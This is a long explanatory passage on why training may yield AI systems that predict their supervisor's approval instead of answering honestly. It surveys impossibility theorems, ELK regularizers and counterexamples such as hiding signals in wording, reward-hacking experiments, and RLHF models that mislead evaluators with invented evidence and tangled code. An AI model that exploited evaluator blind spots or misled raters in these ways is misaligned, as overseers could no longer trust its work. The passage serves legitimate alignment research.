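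In one of their examples, an AI weather reporter receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then gives an answer. The diagram has arrows from the question and the measurements to the answer. It also has arrows from sunshine to the measurements, because sunshine affects them. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature by comparing it with the reading. They can't do this for sunshine, because nobody measures it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. Friedl and colleagues call such a variable *latent* for the developers.

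The diagrams also represent changes in circumstances. If the reports come from a hotter country, the average temperature might rise from 10 °C to 20 °C while the rest of the diagram stays the same. If the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", the reading no longer depends on the wind. A *robustly capable* model gives the answers that maximize expected reward after every such change. If its reward depends on the actual wind, it will ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

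An answer is *truthful* if it is correct. It is *honest* if it is the model's own best guess. In symbols, the answer y to a question about the variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | what the model observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ | what the model observes)

where both probabilities are the model's own. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99 per cent accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he disregards their correct reports and rules out a good goal. He is honest too, but this time the mistake comes from his picture of the world and not from a lack of information.

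Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the two kinds of mistake disappear when a model is capable enough and its observations determine the answer. Its honest answers are then exactly the true ones. This helps developers, who can't see a model's beliefs but can often check facts. More generally, a model that earns a reward for each true answer, and nothing for a false one, does best by honestly giving its best guess, even if it is sometimes wrong.

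### When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes

However, the reward depends on what an evaluator thinks is true. In another of their examples, a human engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct. The model also judges each piece, and gets a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the engineer's and 0 otherwise. An *evaluation simulator* answers with the evaluator's best guess. It is the same as a human simulator, except that the evaluator may be a program.

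The engineer's mistakes are *learnable* if, for some question in training, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth, given what the model can observe. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is a dishonest evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). This is because a robustly capable model always gives the answer with the highest expected reward. On a question where the two differ, that answer is the engineer's most likely verdict, not the most likely truth.

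By this definition, the engineer's mistakes about shared databases are learnable, because the engineer is wrong about them 60 per cent of the time. If the engineer were wrong only 40 per cent of the time, the mistakes would not be learnable, and the honest answer would score higher. A loss measured in bits is more sensitive. Even at 40 per cent, it would reward the model for lowering its confidence on changes involving shared databases.

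The detailed version of the theorem, in the appendix, requires the model to be optimal only on training data that contain a learnable mistake, and the proof shows only that the model gives dishonest answers on those data. The patched rule, which is honest about everything except shared databases, also fits that description. It counts as dishonest because an honest model must always be honest, but its owner would much prefer it to a model that repeats the engineer's opinion on every subject.

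Real models also stop short of the optimum. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites evidence that neural networks learn simple patterns first, so a model might learn "give the right answer" and never fit the exceptions. The paper expects this to correct some errors in the feedback but not the systematic ones, because a simple bad habit such as agreeing with the user can reduce the loss a lot. The engineer's blind spot about databases would probably fall between these two kinds of error.

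### When the evaluator makes none

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is right throughout training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. For example, the engineer might judge all the training code correctly but miss a fault an attacker has hidden in another program. If the training strategy is indifferent between all models that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest model.

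The proof compares two possible goals. One gives a reward of 1 for the answer most likely to be true, and the other for the answer the evaluator would give. As long as the evaluator is always right, the same answers are best under both goals. Friedl and colleagues call this *goal-environment ambiguity*, which means that both goals have the same set of optimal policies in every training situation. The rewards differ on the program with the hidden fault, where "incorrect" gets 1 under the goal of truth and 0 under the goal of agreement, and "correct" gets the reverse.

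A model that understands the world accurately and pursues agreement everywhere would, in training, also give the best possible answers by the standard of truth. A strategy that might produce any model with the best possible training performance might therefore produce this one. The same reasoning applies to any two goals that training can't separate, including the two sets of flight preferences that Alice's choices didn't distinguish.

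Better instruments don't remove the problem unless they remove every possible mistake. They can make latent things observable, as when Johann Galle saw Neptune through a telescope in September 1846, after astronomers had inferred its existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But the theorem's premise still holds as long as there is one question the supervisor would get wrong.

### How much depends on indifference

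The proof depends almost entirely on its premise of indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two models if, as far as the developers know, it could output either one. Indifference therefore depends partly on what the developers know. If someone discovered that gradient descent never finds evaluation simulators, the strategy would no longer count as indifferent, even though the training had not changed.

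"May" also covers a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a developer repeated the same training 1,000 times from different random starting points. The theorem would apply whether 999 of the models were honest or 999 were evaluation simulators, and its conclusion would be true in both cases, since the next run might produce an evaluation simulator. A developer would care a great deal about the difference between these cases, but the theorem provides no information about it.

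The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, as a proof that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. Such feedback does give the two models equal scores, but the training method's inductive bias might still lead it to the same one every time. The theorem therefore shows that correct labels alone can't determine which model training produces, and leaves open whether inductive bias does.

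It also leaves open what developers could do with access to a model's internal workings. In the formal definition, the reward can depend only on variables the developers observe. If they learned to read a model's beliefs, those beliefs would become observable, and they could reward answers that match them. Friedl and colleagues suggest work on this, though it would have to deal with contrived dictionaries.

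Their framework sets that difficulty aside by assuming that the model and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. They acknowledge that without this assumption it might be hard even to define an honest answer. They also assume that the evaluator correctly understands how the world works and errs only through lack of information, an assumption they call overly optimistic. These simplifications make a developer's task easier, so they don't cause the ambiguity.

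The definition of honesty also limits how useful an honest answer is. A model that thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that the diamond is still in the vault is honest, by that definition, if it answers "safe", even though most owners would want to know about the 49 per cent chance that the diamond is gone.

### What a positive guarantee would need

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) look for conditions under which success in training does carry over. They build on PAC learning, a theory of how many random examples a learner needs to be "probably approximately correct" on new examples from the same source. In their extension, *Aligned-PAC learning*, the learner must also generalize from some requirements to others.

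A requirement consists of a loss function, a range of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might be to drive much as people do on ordinary roads, and another to avoid collisions in dangerous situations. If the developers used a single average, a car could make up for hitting rare obstacles by imitating people slightly better on wide, empty roads. Separate thresholds prevent this, because doing better than a threshold earns nothing. The aim is to minimize

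P(average loss on a requirement > its threshold)

where the requirement is a random draw from the whole population of requirements. The *mis-alignment gap* measures how much worse a model does on that population than on the requirements used to train it, by averaging the squared amounts by which it exceeds the thresholds.

The strongest results are about testing a finished model. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to know whether a model's loss exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1 per cent of requirements. One of the theorems shows that the developer can test this by drawing 600 new requirements at random and running the model on 35 new examples of each, or 21,000 examples in all. If the model's loss does exceed the threshold by that much on that many requirements, the model has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 600 tests. This holds for any model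 and any training method, with no assumption about inductive bias, provided the developer fixes the model before drawing the tests.

The results about training need stronger assumptions. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a procedure that repeatedly trains a model, finds the requirements it does worst on, and gives them more weight in the next round. This produces a collection of models, and the system picks one at random each time it is used. They prove that the collection will very probably meet every training requirement on average, provided that a single model could meet them all by some margin and that ordinary training finds a good enough model in every round. The main question they leave open is whether the collection also meets requirements it was not trained on. They can answer this in simple cases, such as a finite set of candidate models whose losses the developer can calculate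 exactly, but not for large neural networks.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's positive results are compatible with the impossibility theorem because they draw new requirements from a known population, so a random sample is informative about the rest, whereas Friedl and colleagues allow the new situation to be anything outside the training data. The guarantee covers only that known population, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name how to construct a population that faithfully represents what people want as another open problem.

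For the software company, much depends on who or what calculates the losses. If the engineer's opinion of the code decides whether each requirement is met, an approval-predicting model will pass all 600 tests, even if the company chooses them at random. A test that runs the payment program under heavy traffic and counts double charges would catch the random pause, but then that fault would no longer be uncheckable.

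## If both rules fit equally well, which does training tend to find?

When the labels cannot distinguish telling the truth from telling people what they already believe, *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* suggests that the AI will choose between them for inscrutable reasons or at random. Researchers have tried to be more specific by estimating how much information it takes to specify each rule, how much computation each rule needs, and how much of each the network already has. They disagree about which rule training favors, mostly because they assume different things about what the network already contains.

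### What each rule can reuse

In 2021, Christiano used illustrative numbers to argue that training would tend to find the approval-predicting rule. In his example, a model of the world takes a trillion bits to specify. The model includes people, because it has to predict what they do. To answer questions as a person would, the network only has to find the part of this model that predicts what the person will write down, which might take 1,000 more bits. To answer honestly, it needs rules that connect words to everything else in the model, which might take 10,000.

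Both rules need the same trillion bits, so these cancel. If L(r | W) is the number of extra bits needed to specify rule r once the world model W is in place, and each extra bit halves a rule's probability, the odds are

P(honest) / P(simulator) = 2^(L(simulator | W) − L(honest | W)) = 2^(1,000 − 10,000) = 2^(−9,000)

The engineer's mistakes would add 1,414 bits to this 9,000-bit disadvantage, which remains even if every label is right.

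The figure of 10,000 is based on the assumption that a model would have to learn language from scratch to follow the honest rule. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on the problem with Christiano, questions this in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021). A model that predicts what people say about diamonds already has to connect the word "diamond" with diamonds, and an honest rule could use the same connection. Hubinger thinks it very plausible that this would remove the whole difference, leaving the two rules about equally simple.

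He also describes two cases in which it wouldn't. The network might predict people by simulating their neurons, in which case it would contain no dictionary that another part of the network could easily read. Or it might contain a convenient summary of how people turn facts into words, including their biases and mistakes. The easiest way to reuse that summary is to copy all of it, and a rule that copies the mistakes is a human simulator.

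Christiano and colleagues start by assuming the opposite. Their reporter is a separate piece of network, and they suppose that a human simulator would have to specify the human's entire Bayes net from scratch. The direct translator would need to specify only where each human concept is located in the predictor, so it looks simpler. Which rule is simpler therefore depends partly on whether the network already has a model of its supervisor that it can use.

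A language model can probably predict much of what people will approve of before fine-tuning begins, since it was trained on an enormous amount of their writing. But it should also have learned from the same text what is true and what people mean by their requests. Predicting the next chapter of a detective novel, for instance, is easier if the model tracks who committed the murder as well as whom the inspector suspects. Fine-tuning can draw on either kind of knowledge. An intent-following model has to connect "fix the double payment" to what it has learned about payments. An approval-predicting model has to do that too, and then work out what the engineer will notice. This second step takes extra computation each time, though perhaps not much if the engineer always judges by the test log.

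### Penalties on the wrong reporter

A developer could try to tip the balance with a *regularizer*, an extra term in the loss that depends on how the reporter works:

total loss = loss on the labelled questions + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the weight of the penalty. With perfect labels, the first term is the same for the direct translator and the human simulator, so training favors the one with the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues considered several penalties that should be higher for the simulator, but found a counterexample to each.

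The first is a penalty on complexity. If the simulator has to describe the whole human Bayes net and the translator doesn't, the penalty should favor the translator. But the human net stays the same size however large the predictor becomes, while the translation can get longer. A predictor that represents the world as rigid objects may be easy to translate. One that represents it as molecules needs a longer translation, and one that uses atoms or fields may need a longer one still. At some point the translation takes more bits to specify than the human net does. Training a separate reporter for each kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, shortens the translation but doesn't stop it from growing.

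The second is a penalty on computation time. A simulator has to work through the human's reasoning for every question, while a translator might just look up the answer. But the look-up also takes a lot of computation if the predictor is large enough. If the predictor has 10 trillion variables and an answer depends on one in a million of them, the translator has to consult 10 million.

However, the translator can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about what happened, while the simulator has to infer it again from the video. This advantage could grow with the predictor, but it helps only if the inference takes the simulator a lot of computation. If the training questions are easy enough to answer exactly using the human net, the simulator's computation stays fixed, and a large predictor again makes the translator slower. Adding questions that are hard for everybody, such as what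 an encrypted message says, doesn't help either, because the predictor can't answer them. The developer needs questions that the predictor has already used a lot of computation to answer, that the simulator would have to answer again, and that people can still label. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they considered this penalty the most hopeful of those they had examined up to that point.

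A third penalty depends on how far through the predictor's calculations the reporter has to read. Suppose a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator can answer "gone" once the predictor has worked out the theft, but the simulator has to read as far as the rip, because the human's opinion depends on it. A penalty on late reading would therefore favour the translator here, but in other cases the human's opinion is settled first. A careful thief might tamper with the camera so well that nobody could notice, and only then decide whether to steal anything. Once the tampering is complete, a reporter can tell that the human will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet worked out whether it is. A reporter that stops at the first sufficient reason for either conclusion will answer "safe", and will do so faster than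 an honest reporter could answer.

The developer could also penalize reporters that work with many different predictors. A dictionary works only with the predictor it was written for, while a simulator needs only the video and could work with almost any predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of one predictor and giving nonsense answers when attached to any other. This adds few bits if the predictor is simple to describe, as a large simulation of physics might be, since every atom obeys the same short list of laws.

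Finally, people could compare the reporter's answers across many cases. If two plans are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where it is obvious on video, they have reason to be suspicious. A simulator would have to keep its answers consistent across every case people might compare, which could take more computation than answering honestly. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists and that, in the worst case, it would take little computation, but they describe their argument for this as far from conclusive.

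### What the prize entries added

Many entries to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 competition were also regularizers. One group rewarded reporters for using the predictor's internal state. Unlike a translator, a simulator gives the same answers whenever the video is the same, so rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state should favour the translator.

The simulator can earn this reward by varying its answers at random. In the earlier example, a person watching the video would put the chance that the diamond was gone at one in 100,000. A simulator could use the predictor's internal numbers as a source of randomness and answer "gone" in about one case in 100,000, regardless of whether a thief had taken the diamond. Its answers would depend on the predictor's state but would contain nothing that the person didn't already believe.

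Random answers are not much use, so a larger group of entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI could use its answers, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. The organizers first objected that a reporter could hide information in its wording. "Yes" and "Yes, it is" mean the same thing to a person but could serve as a 0 and a 1 to another AI. Entrants who prevented this, for instance by allowing only a few fixed answers, won prizes. The organizers' counterexample to those proposals was more contrived. In it, the reporter hides its code in claims that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Many facts about the vault itself are equally uncheckable when tampering is possible, so leaving the moon out of the questions would not remove the problem.

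Another prizewinning idea was to penalize sudden changes in a reporter's answers, because small changes in the world should usually lead to small changes in an honest account of it. For example, a thief might make ten attempts, each time raising a fake screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The simulator answers "gone" nine times and then "safe", while the translator's answers hardly change. But the penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. If the predictor stores its conclusions as something like sentences, inserting a single "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the translator's answers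 have to change suddenly too.

Most of these counterexamples rely on the premise that simulating the human is much simpler and faster than translating. A worst-case test allows that premise, but it may not be true of an actual network. Christiano and colleagues had expected the core difficulty to be finding any loss that is lower for the translator than for the human simulator. After working through their list, they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just a series of technical problems with particular methods.

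### Making honesty pay for itself

Christiano's own early proposal tried to remove the 9,000-bit disadvantage. He reasoned that a network with both a model of people and an honest way of using language encodes language twice. If the honest rule came first, it could help to specify the people, and the bits saved there would make up for the bits used on the rule.

The scheme trains a network with two outputs, or heads, one that predicts the human's answer and one that gives the honest answer. Training works as if it filled in the parameters in two stages. The first stage fills in both heads and half of the world model, but nothing about how people answer questions. The second repeatedly fills in the rest at random until the two heads agree on every training question.

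Suppose people might use the word "diamond" in any of eight ways, so specifying which one they use normally takes three bits. If the honest head already contains the correct usage, and the heads have to agree, the other seven are ruled out and those three bits are no longer needed. With Christiano's numbers, where N is the trillion bits of the world model, the first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits and the second takes N/2 − 10,000. The total is N + 1,000, the same as for the simulator alone.

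That only produces a tie. Christiano would break it by adding some questions that ordinary labellers get wrong, labelled by a slower, more careful process that uses AI assistance. The simple simulator gets these questions wrong. A simulator of the careful process gets them right, but specifying it might take 2,000 bits, which is 1,000 more than the honest head and simple simulator take together. He called the assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic" and thought it unlikely that many of the details would survive.

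*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* explains why they didn't. The scheme doesn't count the bits needed to make the world model meet a condition the network imposes on it, and that condition doesn't have to be agreement between an honest head and a simulator. A rival network could instead require the world model to correctly predict one half of each training input from the other half. This condition takes few bits to state, but only a very good world model can meet it, so the rival gets most of its knowledge of the world, probably including its knowledge of language, without using more bits, which leaves none for the honest head to save.

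Hubinger tried to repair this by making the heads agree on all possible inputs instead of only those in the training data. No human can answer every possible question correctly, so the repaired version has to exempt questions that the human wouldn't understand. The easiest way to satisfy it is to treat the human as understanding nothing, which exempts every question, so the heads never have to agree. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it essentially fatal to the repaired version, as the earlier problem was to the original. He suggested defining a set of basic factual questions without reference to any model of a human. He didn't think this would be especially hard, but he had not worked out a complete scheme.

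### Does training for reward produce a wish for reward?

These arguments compare finished rules, while others concern how reinforcement learning changes a network during training. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) considers a company using human feedback to train one powerful model on many difficult tasks, from software development to writing novels. People's ratings would sometimes be wrong in predictable ways, so a model that worked out what the raters would like, and did that, would score higher than an honest one. Training strengthens whatever scores higher. If the ratings were perfect, the model that worked out what raters like would score no higher than the honest one. Punishing the dishonesty that raters catch might make the model honest, or it might teach the model which kinds they miss.

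Alex Turner objects to a step that often accompanies such arguments, from "training selects for reward" to "the trained model wants reward". In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he describes reward as changing a network's habits. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was doing just beforehand, which was probably recognizing trash and reaching for it. The robot wasn't thinking about the button, so the press doesn't strengthen thoughts about it. If the room were blue, nobody would expect the robot to want blue walls, even though they were present at every reward.

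Turner also argues that selection can't favour reward over the things that always accompany it. If a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things. As in the human-simulator argument, the candidates fit the training equally well, and Turner uses this to argue against the confident prediction that training will produce a model whose overriding goal is a high score.

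Turner's claim is only about *reward optimizers*, which by his definition reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An approval-predicting model need not have that preference. The model that repairs the payment program could have learned to make the test log look clean because clean logs came before every reward, without ever representing its score. It would still add the random pause, so the engineer would still have a problem even if Turner were entirely right about reward. Turner has since stressed that his essay was about valuing the reward signal, which is different from finding an unintended way to satisfy a test.

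He has also withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought that reward-focused thinking could become dominant only if it appeared early in reinforcement learning, and that a system would not yet have a concept of reward at that stage. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could have such thoughts to strengthen from the start. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

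The type of algorithm may also matter. Turner's essay covers methods that adjust behaviour directly after each reward, which include some common ways of training language models. Other methods learn to estimate future reward and choose actions based on those estimates. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, relays an objection from the pseudonymous writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

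### Counting rules and weighing them

Counting the rules that fit the training data is an unreliable way to predict which one training will find, because training doesn't pick among them at random. If it did, it would almost certainly find a bad rule, since far more of them go wrong elsewhere than stay right. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make this point in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), which responds to the claim that most goals a model could have would lead it to scheme against its developers. For any set of training photographs, vastly more functions label those correctly and fail on new ones than succeed on both, so the same counting would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalize.

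This is a good reason not to worry about the rule that outputs "banana" after 2022. It also weakens the case against a translator with one of the 16 possible dictionaries, to the extent that the case depends on the number of wrong dictionaries. It is much less reassuring about the human simulator, which is a single rival rule that generalizes well, but to the wrong thing. An inductive bias that favours simple, general rules might favour the human simulator too.

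In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offer a way to organize these disputes. For each motivation a model might have, they ask whether the behaviour it causes would lead training to strengthen it. Wanting a high score passes this test. So does wanting something else and seeking a high score as a means to it, and so does a collection of narrower drives that together produce well-rewarded behaviour. The motivation the developer intended passes only to the extent that the developer rewards the behaviour it causes, so any flaw in the scoring puts it at a disadvantage. When several motivations would lead to equally well-rewarded behaviour in training, selection can't separate them, and the result depends on which was more likely to form.

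Under this model, which of the two rules training finds depends on the odds before training. Those odds could shift if rewards favour one rule even slightly, or if earlier training makes one rule easier to reach. The model also allows for a result that is neither rule.

### A patchwork of habits

The engineer's model could have learned to trace payments properly in code that resembles its training examples, to copy the engineer's preferences when choosing between designs, and to add a delay whenever a test fails only occasionally. It would then follow intent in some places and predict approval in others, with no general policy for choosing between them. These habits could all match the labels on the 1,000 checkable faults.

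The Alignment Research Center reached a similar idea while looking for counterexamples. Some entrants in its contest proposed training a series of increasingly capable predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalizing changes from one reporter to the next. The first predictor would be so simple that honest translation was the easiest way to answer. After that, updating an honest reporter should always be easier than replacing it with a simulator. The organizers relate this to an optimistic view common among machine-learning researchers, that a system which becomes honest early in training will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

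Their objection is that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of modeling the world. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. One can predict it cell by cell or by tracking "gliders", patterns that move across the grid. A predictor that used cells might start using gliders too, giving them little weight at first. An honest reporter would then need a second dictionary to translate the gliders, and a complete dictionary is a large addition even when the gliders have little weight. If simulating the human requires a smaller addition, training may use the simulator for gliders and keep the translator for cells. The reporter would then switch between honesty and simulation depending on how the predictor stored each fact, which nobody outside could see.

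When the organizers considered forcing the predictor's state through a compressed summary, they thought the best summary would probably be another mixture in practice, translating in some places and imitating a human in others.

With a patchwork, the rule that training finds may differ between database faults and spelling mistakes. A patchwork is in one way less alarming than a thorough human simulator, since some of its answers on hard tasks will be honest. However, its good behaviour on one kind of hard task is weaker evidence about how it will behave on another.

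### Red crosses in a maze

Experiments on small networks can at least show what decides between goals that fit the same training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze. If the object is always a red cross, "find red things" and "find crosses" earn the same reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, such as a red ring and a black cross, and recorded which one it reached first.

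They trained 12 agents on a single object each, and 96 more on one object followed by another. Each agent then chose between the objects in 276 pairs, 100 times per pair. Its choices were fairly orderly, although training had not required this. A single score for each object, fitted to some of the pairs, correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the other pairs.

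Shape tended to count for more than colour, which agrees with earlier findings about this type of image-processing network. The training data didn't favour crosses over red things, so the preference came from the network and the training method. The agents typically valued both shape and colour, in unequal amounts, rather than adopting just one of the two rules.

Earlier training also mattered. After agents learned to value one object's features, they kept some of that value even when trained on a second object without those features. When the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have.

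Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a fixed target. Each of the goal's features gets a share of the increase in proportion to how noticeable it is to the network. Suppose the target is 4 and shape is three times as noticeable as colour. Training on a red cross gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. If the next goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 3 because of its shape, so training adds only 1 more. "Cross" gets 0.75 and "black" gets 0.25. An agent trained on the black cross from the start would have given "black" a value of 1.

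The full model also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. When the researchers fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages.

If language models behaved in the same way, a model that already followed instructions faithfully would have little left to learn from later rewards for approved work, and approval-predicting might never become strong. Likewise, if a model first learned to please raters, faithful instruction-following might never become strong. Developers would then have a reason to care about the order of training even when every label is right. However, the maze results give only modest support for this. A version of Brown and Young's model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as the full one, so order explained fairly little of the variation.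 The experiments also used only one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point per agent. And because a red cross is only a picture, the agents never had to choose between what was true and what an observer would believe.

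## Why might a more capable model predict its supervisor better?

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has a supervisor to learn about, and whatever makes it better at repairing software also tends to make it better at predicting what the engineer will think of the repair. It can interpret more of the engineer's past comments, infer which tests they usually run, and predict which of two fixes they will find easier to follow. The two abilities are separate, but they rely on much of the same knowledge and usually improve together. However, once a model trained on the supervisor's labels is better at the task than the supervisor, further improvement at the task adds little to its score, while predicting the supervisor's mistakes can add a lot.

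### A supervisor who is wrong one time in five

Suppose a supervisor answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed change works, and gets 20 per cent of them wrong. An intent-following model gets 95 per cent right, and its errors are independent of the supervisor's. The two agree when both are right and also, because there are only two possible answers, when both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.76 + 0.01 = 0.77

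The model matches only 77 per cent of the labels, although it is right far more often than the person who wrote them. If the model is right with probability a and the supervisor is wrong with probability e, then

agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

With e at 0.2, the agreement rate is 0.2 + 0.6a. Each extra point of accuracy raises agreement by 0.6 of a point, and a model that is always right matches 80 per cent of the labels. This is the highest agreement an intent-following model with independent errors can reach.

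A model that predicts the supervisor can. Let d be the share of the supervisor's errors that the model foresees, and assume it never raises a false alarm. It works out its own answer, then reverses it whenever it foresees an error. Its agreement with the labels is now 0.2(1 − d) + a(0.6 + 0.4d), which gives these figures:

| Accuracy of the model's own answers | Foresees no errors | Foresees half | Foresees all |
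|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

A model with 95 per cent accuracy passes the 80 per cent ceiling once it foresees more than a sixth of the supervisor's errors. Foresight also helps a model more when it is good at the task, because a model that reasons this way has to know the right answer before it can reverse it. Foresight adds up to 12 points for the model in the top row and up to 20 for the one in the bottom row.

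Random slips still favour neither rule, because foresight pays only on items that the supervisor is more likely than not to get wrong.

It also matters whether the model's errors are independent of the supervisor's. Models learn from human writing, so they may share some of their supervisors' misconceptions. If all of the model's errors fall on items that the supervisor also gets wrong, the two agree on 85 per cent of items. Correcting those errors would lower agreement to 80 per cent, so training on the supervisor's labels would work against the last five points of improvement in accuracy. Whether larger models copy more of a weak supervisor's errors is an empirical question.

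### When the labels contain no errors

When e is zero, the formula reduces to agreement = a. There are no errors to predict, so this pressure towards predicting approval disappears, and only inductive bias determines which rule the model learns.

Few datasets are free of errors, and those errors matter more as the model improves. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 1 per cent of items. If a model is 95 per cent accurate, about 16 per cent of its disagreements with the labels come from the supervisor's errors, and the rest come from its own. At 99 per cent accuracy, the two sources are equal. A model that is always right disagrees with the labels only where the supervisor is wrong, so further training on those labels could teach it only to reproduce those errors. Labels that are accurate enough to train one model may therefore be inadequate for a more capable one.

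### Knowing about an error and acting on it

*Situational awareness* is a model's ability to use what it knows about itself and its circumstances when choosing what to do. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) include in this knowing which behaviour the model's supervisors are looking for and which would make them unhappy. They argue that a model with this knowledge could behave as intended most of the time and exploit flaws in the feedback only where it predicts that nobody will notice.

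The same knowledge has honest uses. A model that knows the engineer misjudges shared databases can remind them to look again, as a colleague could. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to look for biases in reward models, which score outputs in place of people. The language model repeatedly proposed and refined descriptions of what a reward model might wrongly favour. It found known biases and some new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, often preferred answers with redundant spacing or made-up content. A developer could use such a list to repair the reward model, though a model in training could also use it to collect undeserved reward.

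How readily a model acts on this kind of knowledge seems to vary. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of programming problems whose automatic checkers have deliberate weaknesses, of 26 kinds. The researchers fine-tuned models to exploit some of the weaknesses and tested them on others. Models from the Qwen family exploited the new weaknesses significantly more often only when the prompt explicitly asked them to. Models from the GPT-OSS family did so whether or not anyone asked. Both families had become better at cheating, but only one of them used the skill unprompted. (The fine-tuning taught both to cheat, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary training would do.)

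*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related experiment from 2025. Marks and colleagues gave models beliefs about what reward models prefer by using synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a claim as true. The models then behaved in line with those beliefs. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that whether a model acts on what it knows depends a good deal on what else it has learned.

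### Evaluators with three minutes to decide

So far the supervisor's answers have been fixed. In reinforcement learning, the supervisor judges the model's own output, so the model can also influence the judgment by how it presents its work. Ngo and his co-authors cite an early example from 2017, in which people trained a simulated robot claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped the ball, and the people watching rewarded it.

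Suppose the supervisor approves 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and each rewording has an independent chance of approval. A model that can tell which of ten versions of a wrong answer the supervisor would accept gets approval 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), more often than a right answer in its first wording. But with the same skill, it needs only two versions of a right answer to reach 96 per cent. The ability to choose persuasive wording therefore gives a model little reason to prefer a wrong answer if it knows the right one. This suggests that the incentive to give a persuasive wrong answer is strongest when the model doesn't know the right one, or when the supervisor would reject the right one however the model worded it, as the engineer would with the payment fix.

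The best-known experiment with real evaluators comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which used models that are now old and small. The paper studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward imitates people's judgements. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained either on people's judgements of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. Another model wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This was a rough stand-in for human judgement, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with only two or three simple tests.

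People then evaluated outputs from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five hired readers had three minutes per question, and ten students had ten minutes per program. Correct judgements earned them more money. The evaluators approved more outputs after training in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely rose. The last two columns count only the items that the model got wrong both before and after training:

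| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests, and some of its faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

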